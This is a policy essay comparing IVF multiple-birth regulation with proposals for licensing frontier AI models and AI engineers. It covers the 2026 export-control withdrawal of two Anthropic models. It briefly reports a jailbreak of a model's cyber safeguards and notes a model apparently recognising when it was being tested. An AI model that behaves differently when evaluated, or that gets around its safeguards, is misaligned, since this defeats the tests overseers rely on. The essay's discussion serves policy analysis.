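Britain had the stronger system on paper. The HFEA limited most women under 40 to two embryos from 2001, and in 2009 it began requiring every clinic to have a strategy for reducing multiple births. It also set a maximum multiple birth rate, which it lowered year by year towards 10%. Professional bodies helped to design the policy. According to their joint statement, published by Bioscientifica (2013), embryologists and fertility doctors wrote guidelines to help clinics meet the targets.

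In October 2011 the HFEA went further and made the maximum multiple birth rate a condition of each clinic's licence (T123). Two London clinics under the same doctor, Mohammed Taranissi, supported the aim of fewer multiple births but objected to using a licence condition to achieve it. In the High Court, Patterson (2013) ruled in *Assisted Reproduction and Gynaecology Centre* that the condition could not take effect before the clinics' appeal within the HFEA had ended, and that the HFEA had treated them unfairly. She did not decide whether the condition itself was justified.

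The HFEA never got an answer to that question. A month later its board decided to drop T123 from 1 January 2014. The HFEA's *Removal of the licence condition relating to multiple births* (2013) explains that the dispute had used up a good deal of money and staff time, and that it was unfair for the condition to bind every clinic except two. The HFEA said in BioNews that it still saw a pressing need to reduce multiple births. It kept the 10% target as guidance, and it kept the compulsory strategies and its inspections.

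About two-thirds of the British fall between 2009 and 2024 came after 2012, almost all of it without the condition. In her 2021 speech *The role of the regulator*, the HFEA's chair, Julia Chain, presented the decline as progress on an issue where the regulator "lacked formal powers". She credited the HFEA, the professional bodies and the clinics together. Frith and Blyth, by contrast, had described the British limits as legally enforceable rules, while noting the court case.

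Chain's description is closer to what happened after 2013, but it understates the regulator's influence. Clinics still needed a licence from the HFEA, which also published their results. The HFEA rewarded clinics that began with an elective single transfer by charging no fee for the patient's later transfers, with a few exceptions. Advice from a body with those powers is likely to carry more weight than the same advice from a society that a clinic can leave.

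Its weakness is that a few clinics do not respond. The HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 12 March 2025* (2025) record that 92% of clinics were below the 10% target and 52% were below 4%, but a small number consistently exceeded the target. Officials said the HFEA lacked the enforcement powers to deal with these clinics directly. Members kept the target, changed how the HFEA reports clinics' rates, and agreed to turn the target into an upper limit over time.

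### Sweden, Finland, Belgium and Australia

From 2003, a binding rule from Sweden's health authority required doctors to transfer only one embryo in most cases, with an exception where the risk of twins was low. Within a couple of years, only about one Swedish IVF birth in twenty was multiple. Tobias and colleagues cite a study in which the pregnancy rate was 33% before the rule and 37% after it, so the rule does not seem to have made pregnancy less likely. However, Swedish doctors had already begun moving to single transfers, so the decline in multiple births was not entirely due to the rule.

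Finland substantially reduced multiple IVF births through agreement within the profession. Its clinics began choosing single-embryo transfers in the late 1990s, and by the mid-2000s roughly one IVF birth in ten was multiple. Finland had no fertility statute in force until 2007. Its profession was small, and its leading clinics had tested single transfers themselves, which probably made agreement easier than it would be among several hundred competing American clinics.

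In 2003 Belgium limited by law the number of embryos that could be transferred and began reimbursing laboratory costs, and the multiple-pregnancy rate fell from 27% to 11%. Australia regulated less strictly than Britain but provided more generous public funding. A study that Frith and Blyth discuss found a multiple-birth rate of 8% in Australia, less than half the British rate at the time. The study also suggested that the absence of league tables of clinics helped.

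### What the comparison proves

These figures do not show that binding rules consistently beat guidelines. Sweden, which used a rule, moved fastest, but Finland and Australia did well with less compulsion, and America eventually reached a rate as low as Britain's. The figures also cannot isolate the effect of any rule, because several other things changed at the same time.

The most important factor was probably better laboratory technique. Better freezing lets a clinic keep spare embryos for a later attempt, and embryologists have become better at growing and choosing embryos. In Britain the average birth rate per embryo transferred rose from 20% in 2014 to 30% in 2024, while frozen transfers rose from 24% to 48% of IVF cycles. Choosing a single transfer now reduces a patient's chance of a birth much less than it did in 1999. Tobias and colleagues describe a trial in which women who received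 one fresh embryo, followed if necessary by one frozen embryo, had a live-birth rate of 45%, compared with 42% for women who received two embryos at once. None of the births in the first group were multiple, compared with 28% in the second.

Money also matters, because a patient who can afford only one attempt has a reason to risk twins. A Canadian study found that a year of universal IVF coverage raised the rate of elective single transfers and reduced multiple pregnancies. But better funding cannot explain the British decline, because the multiple-birth rate fell throughout the period from 2011 to 2024, while the share of British IVF paid for by the National Health Service dropped from about 40% to 28%.

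The way results are published has changed too. The HFEA now emphasises births per embryo transferred, which favours clinics that transfer one embryo, whereas the chance of pregnancy per attempt favours clinics that transfer two. American reports have begun to show how often treatment leads to a single, healthy baby and to count later frozen transfers from the same egg collection.

Differences between American states give the best reason to doubt that the guideline was the main influence on multiple births. Every state had the same ASRM advice in 2015, but Sunderam and colleagues report that 11% of births to patients from Massachusetts were multiple, compared with 29% for patients from Michigan. Insurance does not fully explain the variation either. Massachusetts and Illinois both required insurers to cover IVF generously, but the share in Illinois was 21%, slightly above the national rate.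 Local habits among doctors must also have had a large effect.

One reading of this history is that guidelines work, but slowly. ASRM tightened its limits as the evidence improved, most clinics followed, and the country reached a very low rate without a national licensing regulator or a court fight like the one over T123. Frith and Blyth wrote in 2014 that they saw little evidence of significant improvement since 2001, but later figures have made that judgement out of date. A legal limit written in 1999 might have allowed three embryos and been hard to amend.

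The other reading is that guidelines fail when patients and clinics both want the risk. Tobias and colleagues, one of whom worked for a maker of fertility drugs, describe a survey in which one in five infertile women said they most wanted a multiple birth. In another study, more than half of the women preferred two embryos even when told that one would work just as well. A clinic that agrees to transfer two gets a satisfied patient and a better success rate. Much of the harm falls on the babies and much of the cost on insurers or taxpayers, none of whom take part in the decision.

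A survey of 170 American clinics shows how such a guideline can have wide support without changing much. About 94% said they followed ASRM's limits, while 35% said they routinely transferred two embryos to younger patients with good prospects. The limits allowed two embryos for these patients, so a clinic could do both, though Tobias and colleagues call this a surprising disconnect. Half of the clinics also said they departed from the guidelines when patients wanted them to.

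The second reading explains the delay better, and the delay was harmful. If American clinics had matched Britain's 2014 rate in 2015, about 3,100 fewer of that year's deliveries would have been multiple. The eventual success fits the first reading, but it came only after better technique had removed much of the conflict between what patients wanted and what the guideline advised. The American record is good evidence that a profession can spread a safer practice once its members have to give up little to adopt it, but weak evidence that a guideline can make them accept a real sacrifice.

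### When a guideline binds

A state can make expulsion matter by requiring membership. An ASRM-backed law in Tennessee now makes SART membership a condition of certifying a fertility clinic, which gives a private association's membership rules some of the force of a licence. An insurer or health service can have the same effect by covering only treatment that meets the standard. AI engineers need no licence to work, so a society of AI developers would start without this kind of support.

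Someone outside the clinic must also be able to detect a breach. Embryo transfers are easy to count, and clinics already report them. Genetic screening of egg and sperm donors is harder to observe, and studies reviewed by Frith and Blyth found that sperm banks and egg-donation programmes applied professional guidelines inconsistently.

Information is not enough unless someone has both the power and a reason to act on it. Courts and insurers cannot be relied on to act when the patient agreed to the risk, paid for the treatment herself and is content with the result. A medical board can act without the patient's support, but usually only after the harm has occurred.

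Even a well-supported guideline influences the average practitioner more than the few who are determined to ignore it. Britain's persistent outliers and Kamrava's transfer of twelve embryos are examples from countries with very different systems. In IVF, a low national rate of multiple births is a large gain for health even if a few clinics misbehave. High compliance would be much less reassuring in a field where a single breach could injure a great many people.

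## Government approval of frontier AI models

Where one breach could injure many people, legislators often require a check before release. Under approval regulation, a company may release a product only after it has run required tests and a government agency has accepted the results. The argument for treating frontier AI this way has four premises:

1. Some models could severely harm people who never agreed to the risk.
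2. Tests can reveal the danger before release.
3. A regulator can judge the results well enough to improve on the developer's own decision.
4. The regulator can enforce a refusal.

The first premise justifies some intervention, but not necessarily a requirement for government approval. If tests cannot find the danger, approval gives false reassurance, and emergency powers might do more good. The third premise can hold even if an agency knows less about a model than its developer does. The agency can still make the better decision, because a developer that delays a release loses customers to rivals, while strangers bear much of the harm if the release goes badly.

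### Early proposals

In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues considered licensing alongside a less demanding option, an authority that could punish unsafe practices without approving each release. They worried that models can have unexpected capabilities, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and that models can spread quickly. Unexpected capabilities also weaken the second premise, since a model could pass every test if its dangerous abilities went unnoticed. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to repeat their risk assessments after release if significant new information emerged.

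*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a full procedure, based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. It would cover any model whose training used more than a set amount of computation:

1. Before training, the developer describes the planned model, the timetable and the capabilities it expects. The regulator verifies the agreed safety and security measures and authorises training.
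2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the regulator lists the requirements for legal deployment and the developer plans experiments to demonstrate each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments, and the regulator checks the results against the list.
4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a deployment card stating the conditions of use and the developer's continuing duties.

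Starting the approval process before training gives some protection against theft and secret internal use of the model, which a check at release would miss. Writing the list of requirements is the hardest part. Aircraft regulators built up their list over decades of investigating crashes, but *Certified Safe* says that a complete list and reliable experiments are among the unsolved problems for AI.

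### How drug approval works

Most proposals take the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as their model. At first, American drug law did not require approval before sale. A 1906 act let the government inspect medicines and remove them from sale. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine tested for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity. It contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mainly outside the United States, Congress also required proof that new drugs were effective.

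A company tests a compound in the laboratory and on animals, then needs the FDA's permission to study it in people. Phase I trials usually involve 20 to 100 people, most of them healthy, and are used to check for toxicity and find a tolerable dose. Phase II trials involve up to several hundred patients. Phase III trials typically involve hundreds or thousands of patients and compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. The company then submits its evidence to the FDA, which can refuse the drug without showing that it is dangerous, because the burden of proof stays with the company throughout.

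Drug trials can show that a side effect is probably rare. If each patient has probability *p* of suffering the side effect, the chance that none of the *n* patients in a trial suffers it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so a trial of 3,000 patients with no cases makes a rate above one in 1,000 unlikely. The calculation assumes that later patients resemble those in the trial, and that nobody is searching for the conditions under which the drug fails.

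Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) argues that drug companies usually cooperate with the FDA because they need its trust for their next application. Even profitable companies need it, because new drugs earn more than old ones. Insurers and doctors also help to keep unapproved drugs off the market. The FDA has less control after approval. In one study the paper cites, companies that had promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008 had completed only 26 of them five years after approval. An AI regulator that approved a model on condition of later testing would need a way to suspend it if the tests were not done.

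### Why frontier AI fits the drug model badly

An AI model is much easier to alter than a drug, whose molecule is the same in its first trial and in the pharmacy. Users can train a model further or connect it to new tools, and either change can affect its risks. Carpenter and Ezell point out that this makes it harder to say when a model counts as new and to combine evidence from different versions.

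In 2026 the US government began defining frontier models by their capabilities. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) describes a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, which officials will use to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The benchmark could help officials identify which models need attention, but not which updates need a new test. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released together in June, illustrate the difficulty because they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. A regulator measuring raw ability could test them once, but one concerned with misuse would have to treat them as two products. Approving a model together with its safeguards, and testing again when either changes materially, would resolve much of this difficulty but would require frequent reviews.

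Carpenter and Ezell's second objection is deep uncertainty. Drug regulators know that many medicines can damage the liver, and they can measure how often this happens. With AI, people can list some harms but not estimate their probabilities, and they may not have thought of others. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, but they look for dangers they have already imagined. Regulators made a similar mistake before 2008, when stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in a test than in use. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said it seemed to be undergoing a test.

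The evaluations available in 2026 reduce this uncertainty for some specific dangers. Testers can, for example, give a model a hacking task. Success is good evidence of a dangerous ability, but a model that fails might still succeed with a better prompt. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards with the American and British governments and others before releasing it. Within days of the release, Amazon researchers had found a partial way around the safeguards. Current tests therefore give a regulator better grounds for refusing approval than for being confident that a model is safe.

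Even a very high block rate can mislead. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new filter blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic says that the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. If so, repeated attempts matter little, but a regulator would have to verify that claim separately from the block rate.

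The third objection is that the risks can spread. A thief can copy a model, or a laboratory in a less strictly regulated country can build a similar one, so one government's refusal to approve a model protects people less than refusing a drug would. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think international agreement matters far more for AI than for medicines. Their history of drug regulation gives some hope, because Europe moved towards the stricter American standards. But a regulator can learn little about this problem by testing a single model. It also has to know what other models can do, since blocking one does little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

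The fourth objection is that the organisations that use a model are often different from the one that trained it. A deployer may introduce a new danger but lack the expertise and information to test for it. Regulators of frontier AI also see much less than regulators do in banking, where American agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022. Training the largest models is easier to monitor than deployment, because it requires big data centres and few companies can afford it.

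Carpenter and Ezell also worry that a model could be dangerous before its developer applies for approval. Someone might steal or misuse an unreleased model, whereas a failed drug can sit safely on a shelf. They raise the possibility of requiring approval for a large training run, some later modifications or the operation of a large data centre. The Hugging Face break-in later showed that a test can cause harm. Requiring more tests of dangerous abilities would make that kind of accident more likely unless the regulator also approved the test facilities.

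Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles to approval are enforcement and the lack of well-established indicators of catastrophic risk. They do not think either makes approval impossible, and they do not propose a particular scheme. The conditions they describe favour a narrow scheme covering a few large developers and specific, measurable dangers, introduced after the government has learned what to measure from registration and incident reports. They concede that this gradual approach has a serious weakness, because the worst harm could occur while regulators are still learning.

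### Voluntary review under the June 2026 order

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, includes some parts of an approval system but gives officials no power to refuse a release. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) says agencies also had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for developers to deal with the government before a release. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, puts the review window at 30 days.

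Senator Mark Warner argued that a purely voluntary scheme would endanger banks and national security. FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) reports that he called Trump's executive order on AI a "watered-down" version of a draft he had seen, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the only change was a shorter deadline for a clearinghouse on software vulnerabilities. BGR also describes the order as scaled back from a draft that Trump declined to sign on 21 May. But an editor's note in Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) says the final text was nearly identical to a draft leaked on 22 May. This fits Bessent's account, though Warner may have seen an earlier draft.

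A voluntary process can still teach officials how to test models and get developers used to sharing them. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but stresses the institutional machinery it creates. If Congress later wanted mandatory review, it could add the power to refuse approval to these arrangements. For now, a developer could decline to take part, at least according to the order's text.

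### How Fable 5 went offline

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration used export-control law to do what the order did not allow. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Amazon's researchers then got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, and the government learned of their report.

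On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

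On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts the number of organisations at about 100. Lutnick lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Four weeks earlier, the President had issued an order stating that it created no power to require clearance before release.

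The two sides disagree about why the government acted. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official who blamed the company's "recklessness" and said it had not taken seriously requests to fix the problem. Several sources told Fox Business that officials had warned Anthropic before the release that Fable 5 would be the first test case for the June order. The article also reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

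Anthropic says the technique exposed none of those special abilities. It says every other model it tested could reproduce the demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Anthropic's own less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes. The source denied that Anthropic had ever refused to fix anything.

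Both accounts are self-interested. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is the most useful technical claim, because an independent laboratory could repeat it. If it is correct, the withdrawal took little away from attackers. Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to identify a technical standard that Fable 5 failed on 12 June and met on 30 June. But the government also complained about how the company had behaved. A regulator may reasonably penalise a developer for responding slowly to a reported fault, provided the developer knows how quickly it must respond.

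### Approval without published criteria

The episode supports the premise that a government can enforce a refusal. One letter was enough to make Anthropic switch off its models, which it could do because it runs them on servers it can control. A letter could not have recalled a model whose files anyone can download. It is much less clear whether the government judged the evidence well, since outsiders cannot compare its decision with a stated test.

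Under American drug law, the government can suspend an approved drug immediately if it poses an imminent hazard, but must then give the company prompt notice and an expedited hearing. Anthropic says it received no detailed written explanation of the concern. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the responsible undersecretary, told a House hearing in July that the decision had gone through no interagency review and that none was required. By contrast, Britain's fertility regulator publishes minutes that show how its committee applied each legal test.

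Anthropic also objected that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks (techniques for getting around its safeguards), so a rule against releasing models with narrow jailbreaks would halt all new frontier releases. If officials tolerate some jailbreaks, developers need to know which ones. A company that cannot predict this has an incentive to block too much. Anthropic's new filter has this drawback, as it stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

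Officials have some good reasons to keep their discretion. Cyberattacks can develop quickly, and the evidence may be classified or reveal a weakness that nobody has repaired. But the government could publish its criteria for severity while keeping the details of an attack secret. Anthropic is drafting such criteria with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their proposal scores a jailbreak on four points:

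- how much ability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many different offensive tasks it works for;
- how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into an attack;
- how easily someone could find or obtain it.

These criteria would have focused the argument over Fable 5 on facts that both sides could test. However, they come from companies whose models the government would use them to judge. Officials could use the criteria as a draft but would have to decide for themselves how high a score justifies withdrawing a model.

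### China's clearance system

China already requires clearance for many AI services, under rules that took effect in August 2023. A company that offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The law calls this filing, but in practice the company cannot launch the service publicly until the regulator accepts the filing. The company assesses its own service against a national standard and submits the results to the provincial office. Officials there can test the service before they pass the application to the national regulator.

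The standard is unusually specific. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The service must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% cap limits the excessive caution that an unpredictable regulator can encourage.

The regulator counted 302 services that had completed the process by the end of 2024 and 611 by 1 November 2025. Another 306 applications had gone through a simpler local registration for products that use a model already on file. China thus handles modified products by clearing public services, with a lighter check for those built on a filed model.

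These numbers show that a government can approve hundreds of AI services without closing the market to newcomers, but they provide little evidence about catastrophic risk. The standard mainly covers the content of answers, starting with material that violates "core socialist values", and the rules exempt research and internal use. A 90% pass rate may be tolerable for merely offensive answers, but it would be far too low for instructions on making a biological weapon, because even one correct answer could be dangerous.

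### Charters for AI companies

Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter framework of October 2026 is among the most far-reaching proposals in the United States. Besides the company charters and approval of high-risk systems described earlier, Jayapal wants isolated government test facilities and a government-controlled shutdown switch. Executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, and charter fees would fund the new federal authority, according to Broadband Breakfast. A company could lose its charter for the worst conduct. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have also backed a licensing bill.

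The framework covers much more than dangerous capabilities. A chartered company would have to recognise unions and give board seats to a union representative, a safety specialist and a public-interest advocate. It could own AI systems or the infrastructure that runs them, but not both, and it could not operate in search or social media. Jayapal's Capitol Forum article, *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), opens with a 19-year-old who died after asking ChatGPT for advice about drugs. Tests for hacking or weapons knowledge would not catch that kind of harm.

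In Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*, Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, supports the plan because banks, drug makers and nuclear operators already have to meet public terms. The comparison is fair only in part, because those industries have specialised regulators with defined tasks, while the authority Jayapal proposes would have to weigh safety together with labour relations and market structure. If it refused a company a charter, outsiders might not learn whether the company's models were dangerous.

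Leaving the largest companies' charters to Congress would revive an old practice. American states once created many corporations through separate acts of the legislature, and moved to general incorporation laws in the nineteenth century partly because the old method encouraged favouritism. Elected members are well placed to decide which risks the public should accept, as Parliament did for embryos, but they are much less suited to judging a company's technical record, especially when the company can spend money lobbying them. The framework has not yet been introduced as a bill, and it does not define an "AI company", so nobody can say how many businesses would need a charter.

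### Would licensing protect incumbents?

Tests and paperwork cost a small developer proportionately more than a large one. Established companies might therefore welcome a licence that keeps rivals out, which is one reason to be wary when they ask for licensing. Carpenter and Ezell add to this worry by suggesting that approval may work best in an industry with few firms, since a regulator can watch them more easily. In earlier work on the FDA, Carpenter argued that approval can favour early entrants and large companies even if nobody has captured the regulator.

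Supporters reply that the cost of training already keeps most companies from building frontier models, and that a high computation threshold would exempt smaller developers. *Certified Safe* put the cost above $100 million for the most capable models in 2024. Their reply holds as long as dangerous abilities require enormous training runs. As methods improve, a smaller company may reach the same abilities below the threshold. The regulator would then have to lower the threshold, bringing in more small firms, or leave some dangerous models unexamined. Public test facilities with fees scaled to revenue would reduce the burden on those firms. Jayapal's framework would break up some concentrations of power, but it would also require companies well below the frontier to obtain charters.

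### Licensing and free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution makes courts suspicious of any rule that requires permission before someone speaks. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state could review films before their release only if the censor carried the burden of proof, decided quickly and allowed prompt review by a court. Approval regulation normally puts the burden of proof on the maker, so a court that treated a model as speech could strike down a central part of an approval system.

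A dispute over encryption came close to testing this. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required an export licence to publish encryption code. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, partly because they gave officials so much discretion. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the court could decide.

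Defenders of licensing answer that software also does things, and a government can regulate what it does. A test of whether a model can break into a computer does not depend on the opinions the model expresses. In May 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, but that was a preliminary view and the question is far from settled. The defence is strongest for narrow tests of dangerous abilities and very weak for content rules like China's. It would also be easier to make for a statute with deadlines and a right of appeal than for the letter Anthropic received on 12 June.

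## Whether AI developers can form a self-governing profession

Even a government that licenses frontier models has to rely heavily on what their developers choose to test and report. Medicine and law deal with a similar gap in knowledge partly by making practitioners answer to their peers, who can judge the work, as well as to whoever pays them. An occupation that wants to govern itself in this way needs:

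- a duty to clients or the public that comes before the employer's interests;
- a tested body of practice against which members can recognise bad work;
- control over who may enter;
- the power to expel members and so stop them from practising.

A disciplinary panel needs an agreed duty and agreed practice to enforce. Unless it controls licences, it also depends on someone else to stop a bad practitioner. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine expelled Michael Kamrava in 2009, but he kept his medical licence until California's medical board revoked it in 2011. A legislature could give AI developers control over entry and expulsion in a single statute, but a shared sense of duty and a tested body of practice would take longer to develop.

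### How AI development differs from medicine

By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, many of them similar to the principles of medical ethics. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argues that this similarity is misleading because AI development lacks four things that help such principles work in medicine.

One difference is that doctors and patients both broadly want the patient to get well, and doctors have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in the patient's best interests. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient. A system's buyer, its users and the people it affects may all want different things, and the developer's employees owe their main duty to the company and its shareholders. Mittelstadt accepts that hospitals also face commercial pressure, but says that strict regulation keeps it in check. The lack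 of a patient does not rule out a profession, since civil engineers have no patients either and their codes put public safety first. Frontier developers could adopt a similar duty to prevent mass harm, but it would settle few of their everyday disagreements.

Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted its first code in 1847, and later scandals, such as the Nazi experiments on prisoners that led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, forced the profession to revise its standards. AI developers come from several disciplines with different habits and obligations. They work in large teams where often no single person fully understands the system, and they may never learn whom it harmed. Some of this has changed since Mittelstadt wrote. The Hugging Face break-in gave developers a very visible failure to learn from, but medicine needed many such failures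 and a long time to turn them into rules.

Mittelstadt's third difference is that medicine has proven ways to turn principles into practice. Ethics committees, accreditation and decisions on earlier cases show doctors how to apply broad commitments to patient care. In AI, people can agree that a system should be "fair" but disagree about what that means, so each developer can interpret the principle as it likes. This criticism applies less to the dangers that concern frontier regulators most, because "do not release a model that helps people make biological weapons" is much easier to turn into a test than "be fair". But passing such a test does not establish that a model is safe, so two competent engineers can still draw different conclusions from the same results.

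Finally, doctors are legally and professionally accountable. Patients can sue them for malpractice, and a medical board can end their careers. The main professional associations in computing, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), can do little more than expel a member, who can still write software.

Mittelstadt leaves open the possibility that AI development could become a profession. He suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with public-sector products such as police facial recognition. He also warns that professional ethics can draw attention to unethical individuals and away from unethical companies and business models. This focus on individuals may be a bigger problem for licensing than the lack of sanctions, because a statute could create sanctions for engineers and still leave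 their employers to decide what they build.

### Sharma's plan for licensed AI engineers

The law professor Chinmayi Sharma makes the most detailed case for a licensed profession in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025). Sharma answers the objection about history by pointing to medicine's past. In the mid-1800s, perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write. A wave of malpractice suits then helped push doctors to seek compulsory licences and longer training. If medicine acquired many of its standards by becoming a profession, AI engineering need not have them all beforehand. The comparison is weaker because medicine took decades to make this change.

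Her scheme has five main parts:

- **Training.** Accredited degrees would include subjects that few AI courses now require, such as safety and ethics.
- **A mandatory licence.** Nobody could build commercial AI products without one.
- **Codes.** Engineers would write technical and ethical standards for different uses of AI and keep them up to date.
- **Discipline.** A board would investigate complaints, and could fine engineers or suspend or revoke their licences.
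- **Malpractice.** People harmed by an AI product could sue the engineers responsible, even if they had no contract with them.

The malpractice standard would expose engineers to liability, but it would also protect them. A jury in an ordinary negligence case may decide that a whole industry's habits are careless, but in a malpractice case the standard of care is the accepted practice of competent professionals, as described by expert witnesses. An engineer who followed accepted practice would usually be safe from liability even if the product caused harm. Sharma notes that another legal scholar, Bryan Choi, doubts that this standard suits AI engineers because the field has no consensus on good practice. She replies that a profession would create that consensus. Until it did, the rule could protect engineers who followed a common but dangerous practice.

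Sharma (2023), in *Setting a Higher Bar*, calls a licensing board created by Congress self-governance with the force of law, but such a board would be a statutory regulator with practitioners among its members, like a state medical board. Sharma also wants lay members on the board and suggests letting a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, enforce the standards. She concedes that medical boards are often short of staff and money, and that practitioners have used licensing to keep competitors out. Better funding and lay members would help with both problems. A board for frontier AI would also face conflicts of interest, because many of the people best qualified to serve on it would work for a handful of companies or own shares in them.

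Licensing individual engineers could also spread safety knowledge. The AMA condemns doctors who withhold new medical knowledge for personal gain, and Sharma thinks a similar norm would help AI engineers share information about serious risks across companies. Engineers could also take their licences to a new employer or use them to attract investors to a new company, whereas licensing companies or models tends to tie talent to established firms.

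Sharma would exempt research that does not lead to a product for the public, just as a scientist testing a treatment in a laboratory is not practising medicine. That exemption could cover internal tests like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in.

Her proposal has reached Congress only as a topic of discussion. A witness mentioned it to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, according to Fordham University's *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*. A lighter version, the "Hinton Oath" proposed in TIME's *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here’s What It Should Say*, needs no legislation. AI engineers who took it would express a duty to the public, but an engineer who broke it could keep working.

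### Could a licensed engineer stop a release?

Sharma's most important claim is that a licence would be a "trump card" on development decisions, letting engineers refuse their employers' orders. A hospital cannot make a doctor see twice as many patients if that would mean committing malpractice. Similarly, she argues, Meta could not force its engineers to openly release a highly capable model if the profession prohibited such releases.

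The argument works if the rule is clear and everyone who could do the job has a licence they could lose for breaking it. The company would then gain nothing by replacing an engineer who refuses, because the replacement would have to refuse too.

Many release decisions are less clear. Suppose a model fails most of its hacking tests but does unexpectedly well on one. A licensed engineer thinks the company should delay the release, so her manager gives the work to a licensed colleague who considers the risk acceptable. The malpractice standard protects the colleague, since Sharma says that a minority opinion is not malpractice if responsible authority supports it. The objector keeps her licence, but the company needs only one qualified engineer who agrees with it to release the model.

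In the 1970s Grace Pierce, a physician at the drug company Ortho, opposed further work on a liquid medicine for children and older people because it contained so much saccharin. Ortho took her off the project, and she resigned and sued, relying partly on the Hippocratic oath. In 1980 New Jersey's highest court accepted that an employer may not dismiss someone for refusing to violate a clear mandate of public policy, and that a professional code can sometimes be the source of such a mandate. It still ruled against Pierce because it saw her dispute as a difference of medical opinion. The court also pointed out that Ortho could not test the drug on people without the FDA's permission. It was easier to deny one doctor a veto when a regulator would check the project later, and frontier AI developers in the United States have no equivalent check to pass.

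A precise professional rule would make it harder for a company to replace a developer who refuses to do prohibited work, but an association may not have the legal power to impose one. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) rule against competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work, but the Court held that antitrust law did not allow this defence. A private association that banned open models could face a similar challenge from companies that compete by releasing them. A public board under active government supervision would face less legal risk, but the government would then be responsible for the rule.

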